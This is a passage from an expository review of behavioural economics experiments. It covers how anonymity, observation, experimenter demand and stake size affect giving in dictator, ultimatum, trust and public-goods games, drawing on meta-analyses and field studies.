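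Other studies have found little or no effect of anonymity. Bolton, Katok and Zwick, in *Dictator game giving*, found no significant effect, according to Koch and Normann (2006). Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, criticized earlier studies for varying several things at once. They changed only anonymity, in the same way, in three common games and found no significant effect in any of them. Vorlaufer (2019), in *Effects of double-anonymity on pro- and anti-social behavior*, had 480 people in rural Namibia play a dictator game and a game in which players can destroy each other's money. Strict anonymity did not change their behavior, but having participants disclose their decisions directly to the experimenter had an effect in one of two treatments.

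Some evidence, however, suggests that anonymity does affect behavior. List and three colleagues let people hide a refusal to contribute to a public good. Participants answered "no" if they had not contributed or if their mother was born in the first half of the year, so a "no" did not reveal whether they had contributed. More people contributed as their decisions became less anonymous, and Levitt and List report that anonymity toward the experimenter and toward other participants both mattered.

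Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, estimated that about 40 percent of people still give something under complete anonymity. To remove recipients as a possible audience, Koch and Normann ran a double-blind game in which recipients did not know that they were part of an experiment or where the money came from. They concluded that the dictators who still gave had purely internal motives.

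### Pictures of eyes

If people respond to observation automatically, even a fake observer might make them more generous. In 2005, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler put a pair of stylized eyes on the computer screen where dictators made their choice. The share who gave anything rose from 55 to 88 percent, although participants had been told they were anonymous. Nettle (2013) considered this result important because it suggested that even a crude drawing can trigger people's automatic mechanisms for detecting a gaze.

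The finding that surveillance cues increase generosity has not held up well. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reported two meta-analyses, one of the amount given (26 experiments, 2,732 participants) and the other of the share of people who gave anything (27 experiments, 19,512 participants). Neither showed a significant effect. In a summary for the psychologists' society SPSP, Northover noted that many studies had reported an effect only under certain conditions, which varied from study to study. One found it only in men, another only toward members of the participant's own group, and others only when few people were around or only when many were. Her meta-analyses did not test these conditions, so the effect could still be real under one of them. A field study, *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among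 anonymous strangers* (Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues, 2018), also found no effect.

Broader reviews have found more support for the idea that images of eyes change behavior. Dear, Dutton and Fox (2019), in *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?*, pooled 15 experiments and found that such images reduced antisocial behavior by 35 percent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *How do eye cues affect behaviors?*, combined 216 estimates covering all kinds of behavior and found a small positive effect. For whether people do something at all, the odds ratio was about 1.26. Applied to Haley and Fessler's control group, that would raise the share of givers from 55 to about 61 percent, well below the 88 percent who gave when shown eyes.

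In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) responded to the negative results by pointing out that Northover's team had, by design, included only studies done under certain circumstances, and that eye images may work better elsewhere. He accepted that the effect may be more fragile and short-lived in economic games, where researchers first documented it. If so, eye images are of little use for judging how much laboratory generosity comes from being watched.

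### Real observers and people one will meet again

Real observers have a clearer effect, though a modest one on average. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) pooled 134 estimates from 117 papers on laboratory games, donations and other helpful acts. The correlation between being observed and behaving generously was 0.14, so observation accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in behavior. The difference between 46 and 16 percent in Hoffman's experiment corresponds to a larger correlation, about 0.33.

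| Who observes | Correlation with prosocial behavior | 95% confidence interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, but people may feel watched | 0.100 | 0.050 to 0.149 | 49 |
| The experimenter only | 0.200 | 0.090 to 0.309 | 12 |
| Other participants | 0.154 | 0.085 to 0.224 | 45 |
| Onlookers who take no part | 0.352 | 0.225 to 0.478 | 12 |

Only onlookers had a significant effect compared with having no observer. Bradley and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggest that the intensity of the observation explains it. In one of the studies, onlookers stood directly behind people playing a public-goods game. The estimate for experimenters is positive but imprecise, so it does not settle the argument over double-blind games.

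The effect also varies greatly between studies. The spread that Bradley and colleagues estimate implies that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.45. *Green when seen?* (Lange, Brick and Dewitte, 2020) reports a result near zero. In this preregistered experiment, real observers were present in the laboratory while participants chose repeatedly between finishing the session sooner and wasting less electricity on a bank of lights. Observation had no detectable effect on their choices.

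Observation had a larger effect in repeated games (0.27) than in single ones (0.11), and a larger effect when a choice could affect how others would later treat the player (0.25) than when it could not (0.12). Both differences would be expected if part of the effect comes from concern for reputation. The effect was also larger in the laboratory (0.17) than outside it (0.08), perhaps because experimenters there can control who sees what.

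A British fruit farm provides an example of reputation affecting behavior. Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul studied its personnel records in 2005. The farm paid pickers according to their output relative to that of their co-workers, so anyone who picked faster reduced the others' pay. Workers picked less when their colleagues could see how much they picked. Levitt and List report that workers did not hold back when they could not monitor each other. This rules out pure altruism as the explanation, because a worker who cared about her colleagues' pay would have held back whether or not they could see her.

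The farm's managers would have learned little about the pickers' cooperation from a double-blind game. The pickers cooperated because others could see them, which was a normal part of the job. A public-goods game in which neighbors can see each other's contributions might have been a better guide. Removing observation helps a game measure private motives, but it can also make the game a worse model of places where people know each other.

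### Avoiding the request

A dictator game also forces people to make a decision they might have preferred to avoid. In *What You Don't Know Won't Hurt Me* (2006), Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let dictators who had $10 leave with $9 instead. The recipient would then get nothing and never learn that there had been a game. About a third of dictators took the offer.

Preferences over money alone cannot explain this choice. A selfish dictator could have stayed and kept all $10, and a generous one could have kept $9 and given the recipient $1. The dictators who left paid a dollar so that the recipient would have no reason to think badly of them. When the recipient would never learn about the game, hardly anyone left. Although Andreoni and Bernheim did not design their model to explain these exits, it does so because leaving quietly lets dictators be selfish without anyone concluding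 that they are.

Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber studied how selection affects the same behavior in *Sorting in Experiments with Application to Social Preferences* (2012). Some participants had to play a dictator game, while others could skip it. People shared much less overall when they could opt out. Many of those who share when they have to play are therefore reluctant sharers, who would rather not be asked. Paying people to enter the game raised participation but tended to attract those who shared little.

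*Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), by Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier, reports a door-to-door fundraising experiment in which some households found a flyer on the doorknob beforehand giving the time of the visit. People who enjoy giving could then arrange to be home, and people who dislike refusing could arrange to be out. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, mostly because there were fewer gifts under $10. Using a model of these choices, the researchers estimated that refusing a solicitor in person felt as bad as losing $3.80 for a local charity and $1.40 for one from out of state.

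The 28 to 42 percent is only a rough guide to the share of giving that people do not really want to do. Some people who ticked the box may have been willing to give but did not want a visitor, and some who opened the door may still have given out of embarrassment. Still, a good part of the giving depended on the donors having no easy way to avoid the request. A dictator game resembles the visit without a flyer, so it will overstate generosity wherever people can avoid being asked.

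### Dictators who do not know they are in a game

The most direct way to remove the experimenter's influence is to run a dictator game with people who do not know they are playing one. Two studies that did this got opposite results.

*Natural-Field Dictator Game Shows No Altruistic Giving* (Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer, 2013) tested whether people at Las Vegas bus stops would share casino chips when they didn't know they were in an experiment. An actor working for the researchers said he was in a hurry to leave town and gave his leftover chips to someone waiting for a bus. A second actor stood nearby, and in one version the first suggested that the two could share the chips. Nobody gave the bystander anything. When the researchers told other people at the bus stops that they were taking part in an experiment, those people gave similarly to participants in laboratory dictator games.

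In *From the Lab to the Field* (2014), Jan Stoop mailed Dutch households envelopes of cash that appeared to be meant for someone else. The households could keep the money or send it on. Stoop compared them with students and members of the general public who knew they were in an experiment, some in the laboratory and some at home. All the groups were about equally generous, so knowing about the study made no visible difference.

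The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the money belonged to different people. At the bus stop, the chips were a gift, and the bystander had no more claim to them than any other passer-by. The cash in the envelope already belonged to the addressee, so keeping it was closer to stealing than to being ungenerous. In Andreoni and Bernheim's notation, the fair share *x*^F was probably close to 0 at the bus stop and close to 1 for the envelope. In an ordinary dictator game, an experimenter provides money for two people and asks one of them to divide it, so one half is the obvious fair share.

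The settings also differed in how exposed people were. The envelope had come to a particular address, so a householder might have wondered whether the sender would ask about it, while a traveler in Las Vegas could get on a bus and disappear. But physical presence alone cannot explain why only the addressee got anything, because the bystander was there and the addressee was not. Telling people at the bus stop about the experiment may have made them feel watched, but it also turned a lucky gift into a task about dividing money, which gave them a reason to think that some of it should go to the other person.

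## Experimenter demand effects

An *experimenter demand effect* is a change in a participant's behavior caused by her guess about what the experimenter wants. A traveler at a Las Vegas bus stop, for example, may start to guess when she learns that the casino chips in her hand are part of an experiment. Demand effects can occur even when nobody can link a choice to the person who made it. One of Hoffman's double-blind dictators might give $3 because dividing the money seemed to be the point of the exercise.

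A player who thinks the researchers hope to find generosity may give more than he would like, and one who thinks they want to demonstrate free riding may contribute less. In 1985 Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton told players in an ultimatum game that they would be doing the experimenters a favor by maximizing their winnings. Critics objected that this instruction could produce the selfish play the experiment was meant to test for.

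### Orne's good subjects and Zizzo's two kinds of demand

The idea of demand effects comes from research on hypnosis. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, wanted to know whether hypnotized people obey more readily than others, so he looked for tasks that awake people would refuse, but could not find any. His team gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. They took away the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. The experimenter gave up after five and a half hours. Other participants continued for hours even though a card told them to tear each completed sheet into at least 32 pieces. Afterwards, they explained the task as an endurance test or something similar.

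These were informal trials with three or four people in each group, and they show obedience to explicit instructions more than bias in choices the experimenter leaves open. Orne also claimed that volunteers want to be "good subjects" whose behavior confirms the hypothesis. He used the term *demand characteristics* for all the cues that convey the hypothesis, including campus rumors, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment, for example, can guess that the experimenter expects a change. Orne suspected that such cues work best when they are not obvious, because a participant who fully realizes what the experimenter expects may act against that expectation in an effort to be honest.

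Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, defined the effect as a change in behavior due to cues about what behavior is appropriate, and argued that it can be social or purely cognitive. Social demand involves pressure from the experimenter, whereas cognitive demand can affect people who have no wish to please anyone. For example, a dictator who receives $10 and instructions for passing some of it on may conclude that the task is about giving.

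Zizzo also argues that demand usually threatens a conclusion only if it is positively correlated with what the hypothesis predicts. If demand adds $1 to every gift in both conditions, the average gift is a dollar too high but the difference between the conditions is unaffected. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, give an example in which demand does change the difference. A dictator would like to give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the game. He infers that the experimenter wants generosity when the recipient knows and selfishness when the recipient does not, so he gives $5 in the first case and nothing in the second. The experimenter reports an effect of $5 when the true effect is zero. Random assignment does not remove this bias, because the condition itself creates the demand.

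### Putting bounds on hidden demand

Nobody can observe what a participant would have done with no thought of the experimenter's wishes. De Quidt and colleagues try to trap that choice between two others by creating demand on purpose. They tell one group that they expect people to choose a high action, such as a large gift, and tell another group that they expect a low one. Write *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ for the average choices of these two groups, *a*ᴸ for the average in the ordinary game with its hidden demand, and *a* for the average without any demand. They assume that

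$$a^- \le a^L \le a^+ \qquad \text{and} \qquad a^- \le a \le a^+.$$

The left inequality means that any change in people's choices is in the direction of the message. The right inequality holds if the message is at least as strong as any opposing hidden cue, and it gives the interval for the demand-free choice.

The researchers used two wordings. The weak message to dictators began "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will" and predicted larger or smaller gifts than usual. The strong message asked for larger or smaller gifts, beginning with "You will do us a favor if you", a phrase adapted from the 1985 ultimatum instructions. About 19,000 people took part in seven online experiments in 2016 and 2017. About 16,000 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, and the rest from a panel representative of the US population.

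In the dictator game, MTurk participants divided $1. Those who received the strong message to give less gave 25.1 cents on average, and those who received the strong message to give more gave 43.4 cents, so the demand-free gift should lie between these two amounts. The average in the ordinary game was 28.2 cents. The weak messages produced a much narrower interval, from 31.8 to 38.2 cents. The ordinary average in that experiment was 31.3 cents. Under the first assumption, it should not fall below the interval, but the half-cent gap is well within sampling error.

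To compare tasks, the researchers divided the width of each interval by the standard deviation of choices in that task.

| Task | Width with weak messages | Width with strong messages |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Ultimatum game, offer | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| Ultimatum game, lowest acceptable offer | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Trust game, amount sent | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Trust game, amount returned | 0.29 | 1.06 |
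| Reporting coin flips (lying pays) | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| Risky investment | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Investment with unknown odds | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Money now or in a week | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Pressing keys without pay | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys for pay | 0.08 | 0.23 |

(The negative width means that people whom the researchers expected to work less worked slightly more, a difference well within chance.)

De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest, emphasizing that the interval with weak messages is 0.13 standard deviations wide on average. That average is somewhat too reassuring for social preferences, because the width averages 0.21 across the five dictator, ultimatum and trust choices and 0.07 across the other six tasks. The wider intervals allow for larger demand effects in these games but don't prove that the effects are larger.

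The method extends to treatment effects. With subscripts 1 and 0 for the treatment and control conditions,

$$a_1 - a_0 \in \left[\,a_1^- - a_0^+,\;\; a_1^+ - a_0^-\,\right].$$

In the key-pressing task, paying one cent per 100 points raised the average score by 541 points. To find the smallest effect consistent with strong demand, the researchers compared paid workers asked to work less with unpaid workers asked to work harder. The paid workers still scored 177 points more. The opposite pairing gave the largest effect, 949 points. Demand could therefore distort the size of the effect considerably, but it could not explain why pay increased effort. With weak messages, the range was only 530 to 588 points.

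### When the bounds fail

If people did the opposite of what the experimenter asked, the interval's upper and lower bounds would swap. To count such people, the researchers had about 1,000 participants play a dictator or investment game twice, first normally and then with a strong message from the experimenter. About 65 percent moved in the direction of the message, 30 percent did not change their choice, and 5 percent moved against it. These results give little support to Orne's suspicion that people resist obvious cues, and the few who did resist hardly affected the intervals.

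It is harder to know whether the message was strong enough. In the model behind the method, a participant's belief about the experimenter's wishes runs from −1 (certainly a low action) to +1 (certainly a high one). Suppose the ordinary instructions hint at generosity with strength *p*ᴸ, and the message asks for selfishness with strength *p*ᵀ. Her belief is then

$$\frac{p^L - p^T}{1 - p^L p^T}.$$

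Suppose a hint that the researchers want larger gifts has strength 0.5, and a message asking for smaller gifts has strength 0.8. The participant's belief about what the researchers want is then −0.5, where a negative value means smaller gifts. She gives less than she would without any demand effect, so her gift is a valid lower bound. If the message has a strength of only 0.3, her belief is still about +0.24. She then gives more than she would without a demand effect, even though the researchers asked for less, and her demand-free gift lies below both bounds. A message may also be weak because participants have learned to distrust experimenters.

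No experiment can check this assumption directly, so de Quidt and colleagues compared their results with earlier attempts to change demand in dictator games. In their own experiment, gifts were 17 percent lower after the weak message to give less than after the weak message to give more, and 42 percent lower with the strong messages. The earlier attempts, four studies of double-blind procedures and one of a white foreigner's presence at sessions in Sierra Leone, found an average difference of about 21 percent. In two studies by Hoffman and her co-authors, giving fell by about as much as the strong interval or more. The comparison is loose, since anonymity can change giving for reasons other than demand, but it suggests the weak interval is not always wide enough.

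A message saying that researchers expect larger gifts might also change the choice it is supposed to bracket. A participant may take it as information about what is normal, and give more because she wants to follow the norm. Some of the increase in giving would then have nothing to do with pleasing anyone.

The method's most serious limitation for external validity is that it varies only the messages about giving and holds the rest of the experiment fixed. Dictators whom the researchers asked to give less still gave away a quarter of the money, so a wish to please can hardly be the only reason people give in this game. But all of them had been given money and invited to pass some of it on. Nicholas Bardsley and List have argued that much dictator giving is an artifact of this situation, because the lack of an option to take money is itself a cue to give. This cue creates a demand effect of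 Zizzo's cognitive kind, which messages about giving more or less do not remove.

### Tests on treatment effects

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether demand creates false treatment effects by repeating five well-known political science survey experiments with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, respondents read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some versions emphasized the group's right to free speech. Mummolo and Peterson gave randomly chosen respondents information about the study's purpose, from a hint to the hypothesis itself. On average, this did not change the treatment effects. When they also offered money for answers that fit the hypothesis, effects shifted in some experiments, but the pooled results still showed no detectable difference.

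A respondent in such a study who wants to help the researchers sees only one version of the article, so she has to guess what the other version contains and how her answer should differ from the answers of people who read it. A dictator doesn't face this difficulty, because she can only give more or less. The survey results are therefore good evidence about comparisons between groups but provide little evidence about the level of giving in a game.

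In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could make a known effect disappear by strongly asking participants on the two sides of a comparison to behave in opposite ways. The participants were 236 students from a laboratory pool in Pittsburgh, 756 MTurk workers and 732 people from Prolific, another recruitment platform. In one task, each student had $20 and could donate to a food bank. The food bank received $8.92 per student without matching and $17.54 when the researchers doubled donations. When the researchers asked for low donations where they doubled the money and high donations where they did not, the difference shrank to $6.20 but remained highly significant.

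None of their attempts eliminated or reversed a directional effect in any of the three groups. However, when online participants chose how much money to move from an earlier payment to a later one, opposing requests produced a significant difference between two versions of the task that earlier research had found to be equivalent. Large samples make such false effects more likely, because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when enough people take part.

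The responses were also much smaller. On MTurk and Prolific, choices differed by about 0.2 standard deviations between the strong low and high requests, compared with 0.6 in the earlier study. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that changes in the pool of workers, differences in design, or better quality controls could explain the gap. Their wording may also have mattered, since they asked for "a higher (lower) action" without naming the action. The students came from a laboratory pool but took part online, so the result does not settle how people respond to an experimenter in the same room.

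*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* also tested explicit cues and found no evidence of such effects. Its three preregistered experiments had 2,254 participants and included a dictator game among the tasks. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence and remedies in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* They judge the likely impact to be limited and consider good design normally sufficient. All three had worked on the earlier bounding studies, so their verdict is informed but not independent.

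### Other ways to reduce demand

Most researchers try to keep participants from guessing the hypothesis, some with cover stories and others by burying the important question among unrelated ones. Zizzo recommends *non-deceptive obfuscation*, which means making the purpose hard to guess without telling participants anything false. The aim is to make their guesses unrelated to what the hypothesis predicts. Participants will still guess something, as Orne pointed out, and a wrong guess can also change their behavior.

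Economists also use abstract instructions to avoid the biases and demand effects that a richer context can bring, according to *Experimental methods revisiting* (2026). But participants may supply their own context, as the Orma did when they recognized the public-goods game as a *harambee*.

Experimenters can also show each person only one condition. A dictator who divides $10 with a stranger who knows about the game, and then with one who does not, can see what the researcher is comparing. If different people play the two versions, no participant sees the comparison, but the researcher needs a larger sample.

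Orne warned that a "pact of ignorance" can undermine the practice of asking participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. Participants know that guessing the purpose may disqualify their data, and the experimenter does not want to lose the data either, so neither presses the matter.

Another approach is to measure how eager each person is to please the experimenter. In 2014, Kei Tsutsui and Zizzo told participants that it would be nice if some of them chose lotteries that were plainly worse than the alternatives, and counted how often each person did. Winichakul and colleagues note that this measure did not correlate with participants' other decisions. De Quidt and colleagues suggest repeating the game at the end of a session, this time with a message. In their data, this gave nearly the same intervals as using separate groups, with far fewer participants. It also measures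 how much each person changes her gift when asked, and researchers can take this into account when they use her first gift as a measure of her generosity.

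## Stake size and hypothetical payoffs

Players in a typical laboratory game divide about $10, and players online often divide $1. Critics suspect that people are generous in these games because generosity costs them so little. To test this, researchers can raise the sum, for example from $10 to $100. They can also compare people who play for real money with people who play for hypothetical money. Larger sums and hypothetical money affect the games differently, so evidence about one does not establish the effect of the other.

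### Why the stakes could matter

A responder who rejects a 20 percent offer in the ultimatum game gives up $2 if the pie is $10 and $200 if it is $1,000. She should therefore reject such offers less often as the pie grows, unless her satisfaction from punishing an unfair proposer grows as fast as the money. The economist Lester Telser asked readers to imagine a pie of $10 million. Someone who would turn down a cent out of $10 might well accept $1,000 out of $10 million, although it is a smaller share.

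Larger stakes give proposers conflicting incentives. If they expect responders to accept smaller shares of a large pie, they can offer less, but a rejection also costs them more. A proposer who is sure that a 40 percent offer will be accepted can keep $6 of a $10 pie or $6,000 of a $10,000 pie, and he may be less willing to risk the $6,000 by offering less.

Dictators face no risk of rejection, so raising the stakes changes only the cost of giving. A dictator who gives $3 out of $10 and $20 out of $100 lowers the share she gives from 30 to 20 percent but gives almost seven times as much money. Levitt and List expected the share given to fall as stakes rise, and most studies of stakes measure that share.

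In the trust game, higher stakes mean that the first mover risks more money on a stranger. The second mover is in much the same position as a dictator. In a public-goods game, players lose the same fraction of each token they contribute, but each token is worth more.

### Ultimatum games for weeks or months of income

Researchers can afford much higher stakes, relative to income, in countries where wages are low. Slonim and Roth (1998), in *Learning in High Stakes Ultimatum Games*, ran a 1994 experiment in Slovakia in which each person played ten games, each against a different anonymous opponent. Cameron (1999), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, had Indonesian students play twice, first for 5,000 rupiah and then for 5,000, 40,000 or 200,000. The group that stayed at 5,000 shows how much choices change with practice alone.

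| Experiment | Pie | Value in local terms | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slonim and Roth | 60 crowns | 2.5 hours' wages | 45% | 17% |
| | 300 crowns | 12.5 hours' wages | 46% | 12% |
| | 1,500 crowns | 62.5 hours' wages | 42% | 9% |
| Cameron | 5,000 rupiah | about 2 days' spending | 40% | 31% |
| | 40,000 rupiah | about 18 days' spending | 45% | 9% |
| | 200,000 rupiah | about 3 months' spending | 42% | 10% |

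(The Slovak offers come from the first game and leave out a few proposers with unusual patterns, while the rejections cover all ten games. The Indonesian figures come from the second game.)

Neither experiment found significantly lower offers at higher stakes among people new to the game. In Slovakia, however, proposers who began by offering at least 35 percent gradually reduced their offers at the two higher stakes but not at the lowest. Slonim and Roth think these proposers were learning that responders rejected less often when stakes were higher. If so, a game played once may understate how much large stakes reduce the offers of people who bargain regularly.

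Responders were more sensitive to the stakes. The Slovak responders rejected 25.6 percent of offers below half at the lowest stakes, 16.0 percent at the middle stakes and 13.6 percent at the highest. In Indonesia, Cameron estimated that responders were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a given share of 200,000 rupiah than the same share of 5,000 in the second game. Her evidence is weaker, because a joint test across all three stakes was not significant (p = 0.18).

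Some people still rejected large sums. Three of the 22 Slovak responders who were offered 40 percent at the highest stakes rejected it, each giving up about 25 hours' wages. One Indonesian student rejected 41,000 rupiah, roughly what he spent in a month.

Andersen, Ertac and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, raised the stakes further in eight villages in Meghalaya, in northeast India. The stakes were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees, and a day's wage was about 100 rupees, according to Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*. The largest stake was worth about 200 days' wages. Only one of the 24 responders at that level rejected an offer, and Andersen and colleagues concluded that rejection rates approach zero as stakes rise. They also gave randomly chosen participants money beforehand to see whether wealthier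 people could better afford to reject offers. Participants without this money rejected somewhat less often, but the difference was not significant.

### Why responders need low offers

Earlier experiments had found little effect of stakes on responders, partly because most proposers made offers that almost everyone accepts. In Slovakia, 76 percent of offers were at least 40 percent of the total. Slonim and Roth estimated from their data that the rejection rate for a 45 percent offer falls from 9.4 percent at the lowest stakes to 1.5 percent at the highest, and for a 25 percent offer from 77.8 to 33.4 percent.

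With 20 responders at each level, those rates imply about 16 rejections versus 7 if every offer is 25 percent. If every offer is 45 percent, they imply about 2 versus none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slonim and Roth confirmed the problem by simulating 500 experiments in which stakes had a real effect. Analyzing only the first game detected the effect less than one time in twenty, while analyzing all ten games always detected the difference between the lowest and highest stakes.

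Overall rejection rates can also mislead because higher stakes may change which offers responders receive. In Cameron's largest game, the number of proposers offering less than 20 percent fell from 9 to 3 out of 37 when the pie rose to 200,000 rupiah. Responders would then have rejected offers less often even if their attitudes had stayed the same. Her regression therefore compares responses to equal shares.

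In India, Andersen and colleagues used a design that produced many low offers. A single rejection among 24 responders would mean little if most of them had been offered nearly half. Another option is the *strategy method*, which asks every responder in advance which offers she would accept. This shows how each responder would answer every low offer, but the method itself can change how people respond.

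### Dictator, trust and public-goods games

The meta-analysis by Larney and colleagues pooled 31 comparisons of higher and lower real stakes, with 3,233 participants, and covered only offers. Higher stakes reduced the share that dictators gave by 0.145 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.02 to 0.27). The effect on ultimatum offers was practically zero, at 0.017 standard deviations. The difference between the two games was not statistically significant, so the evidence that stakes matter more to dictators is only suggestive.

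The results of de Quidt and colleagues imply that gifts have a standard deviation of about 27 cents when dictators divide $1. With that spread, the estimates above mean that higher stakes lowered the average gift by about 4 percentage points, for example from 28 to 24 percent of the money. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 point to about 7.

Most of the dictator experiments compared fairly similar sums. In the median one, the high stakes were $20 and only 4.5 times the low stakes. To see whether bigger contrasts have bigger effects, Larney and colleagues fitted the line

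$$d = -0.048 + 0.243\,\log_{10} r,$$

where *d* is the fall in the share given, in standard deviations, and *r* is the ratio of the high stakes to the low. For a hundredfold increase it predicts a fall of 0.44, or about 12 percentage points. A dictator who gives 28 percent of $10 would then give about 16 percent of $1,000. Her gift would rise from $2.80 to $160.

The line is uncertain (p = 0.09 in an ordinary two-sided test) and depends on the few experiments with large differences in stakes. The only comparisons of dictators across a hundredfold difference come from a study by Leibbrandt and others in Bangladesh, where the stakes were about one and 100 days' wages. In the ordinary version of the game, with 45 participants, the share given fell by 1.1 standard deviations at the higher stakes. It hardly changed in a version where dictators took money from the other person.

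Many earlier experiments were too small to estimate the effect of stakes precisely. Jeffrey Carpenter, Eric Verhoogen and Stephen Burks had 40 dictators divide either $10 or $100. They estimated that the share given fell by 0.33 standard deviations at the higher stake, or about 9 percentage points, with a confidence interval running from a rise of 8 points to a fall of 26. Larney and colleagues criticize papers like this one for reporting "no effect" when the result was only too imprecise to be significant. Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren compared $10 with $40 among 52 dictators, and their estimated fall of 0.11 standard deviations is just as uncertain.

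A ratio also doesn't reflect how much the money is worth to the people playing. Raihani and others offered $1, $5 and $10 to online participants in India and the United States. Dictators in India gave a smaller share when the sum was larger (0.32 standard deviations), while those in the United States gave the same share at every sum. Ten dollars buys more in India, so the rise from $1 to $10 may have mattered more there.

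*Does stake size matter in trust games?* (Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, 2005) found that first movers in rural Bangladesh sent a smaller share as the stakes rose. Most still sent substantial shares at very large stakes, and the share that second movers returned did not change. First movers may have become less trusting, less generous or more worried about losing money, but the amount sent does not show which. Experimenters often offer large sums on a small budget by paying only some players at random, but Johnson and Mislin found that this also affects how much first movers send. In the public-goods game, Kocher, Martinsson and Visser found no significant effect of higher stakes on contributions or punishment.

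### Real and imaginary money

In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) tested whether paying as little as $1 changes behavior. They randomly assigned 756 MTurk workers to one of four games, played either for up to $1 or for points worth nothing. Everyone received 40 cents for taking part.

Money made the clearest difference in the dictator game, where average giving fell from 43.8 percent without stakes to 33.2 percent with them. Offers in the ultimatum game rose from 46.1 to 49.7 percent, a difference of borderline significance. Responders' lowest acceptable offers did not differ significantly, but more of the unpaid responders gave inconsistent answers, accepting a low offer while rejecting a higher one. Amir and colleagues found no significant effect in the trust or public-goods games, but with only about 95 people in each condition, they could easily have missed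 differences of a few percentage points.

A larger experiment did not reproduce the dictator result. In *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024) had 1,195 UK residents divide £1. They paid one group for certain, gave another a one-in-ten chance of payment and told the third that the money was hypothetical. Average giving was about 42 percent in all three groups. Dictators dividing hypothetical money were no less likely to keep everything. They were 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an equal or nearly equal split and 2 to 3 points less likely to give everything away.

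The average of 42 percent is unusually high and close to what Amir and colleagues found *without* payment. This may be partly because the British participants knew they had an even chance of ending up as the recipient and so considered both positions, while Amir's dictators did not know that they would later play the other role. If participants were already strongly inclined to divide the money equally, making it hypothetical could do little to increase their generosity. Brañas-Garza and colleagues also list some earlier studies in which unpaid dictators divided more equally and others that found no difference.

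The group with a one-in-ten chance of payment did not behave visibly differently from the group that was certain of payment, although its expected stakes were only 10 pence, a tenth as large.

In Cameron's experiment, hypothetical play distorted responders' choices much more than proposers' offers. Forty pairs of Indonesian students imagined playing for 5,000 and then 200,000 rupiah. Their offers resembled those in the real game, but they accepted only 47 percent of offers in the first round, compared with 79 percent among students who played the same sequence for money. Controlling for offer size, unpaid responders were about 26 percentage points more likely to reject in the first round. Rejecting an imaginary offer lets responders express anger at the proposer without giving up any money.

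Hypothetical choices are therefore a fair substitute for paid ones in measuring the average ultimatum offer. They may also be adequate for measuring average behavior in trust and public-goods games, but the evidence for this is mainly Amir's comparison with $1 stakes. They are unreliable for measuring responders' rejections. In dictator games, they can raise average giving by about 10 percentage points or leave it unchanged, and they tend to produce more equal splits than paid choices do.

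### Do small sums exaggerate generosity?

Small stakes don't explain generous ultimatum offers. Proposers offered over 40 percent even when the sum was worth three months of their spending, although fear of losing so much money may have kept those offers high. Small stakes exaggerate how often responders pay to punish unfairness, so predictions based on $10 games would overestimate how often large negotiations break down.

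The dictator game provides the best test of the critics' claim because dictators have no rejection to fear. As Levitt and List expected, dictators give a smaller share of larger sums, but the share falls by about 4 percentage points on average, which leaves most of the usual 28 percent unexplained. Many acts of generosity outside the laboratory, such as tipping or giving to a collector at the door, also involve small sums, so a $10 game may already have realistic stakes for studying them.

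Nobody has good evidence on how people would divide a house or an inheritance in these games. By Larney's line, the stakes would have to rise about 3,000-fold, from $10 to $30,000, for the share given to fall by 0.8 standard deviations, but no dictator experiment in the meta-analysis raised the stakes more than a hundredfold. The relationship could also change at very large sums. A dictator with $10 million might give a larger share than one with $10,000 because she could give away half and still be rich.

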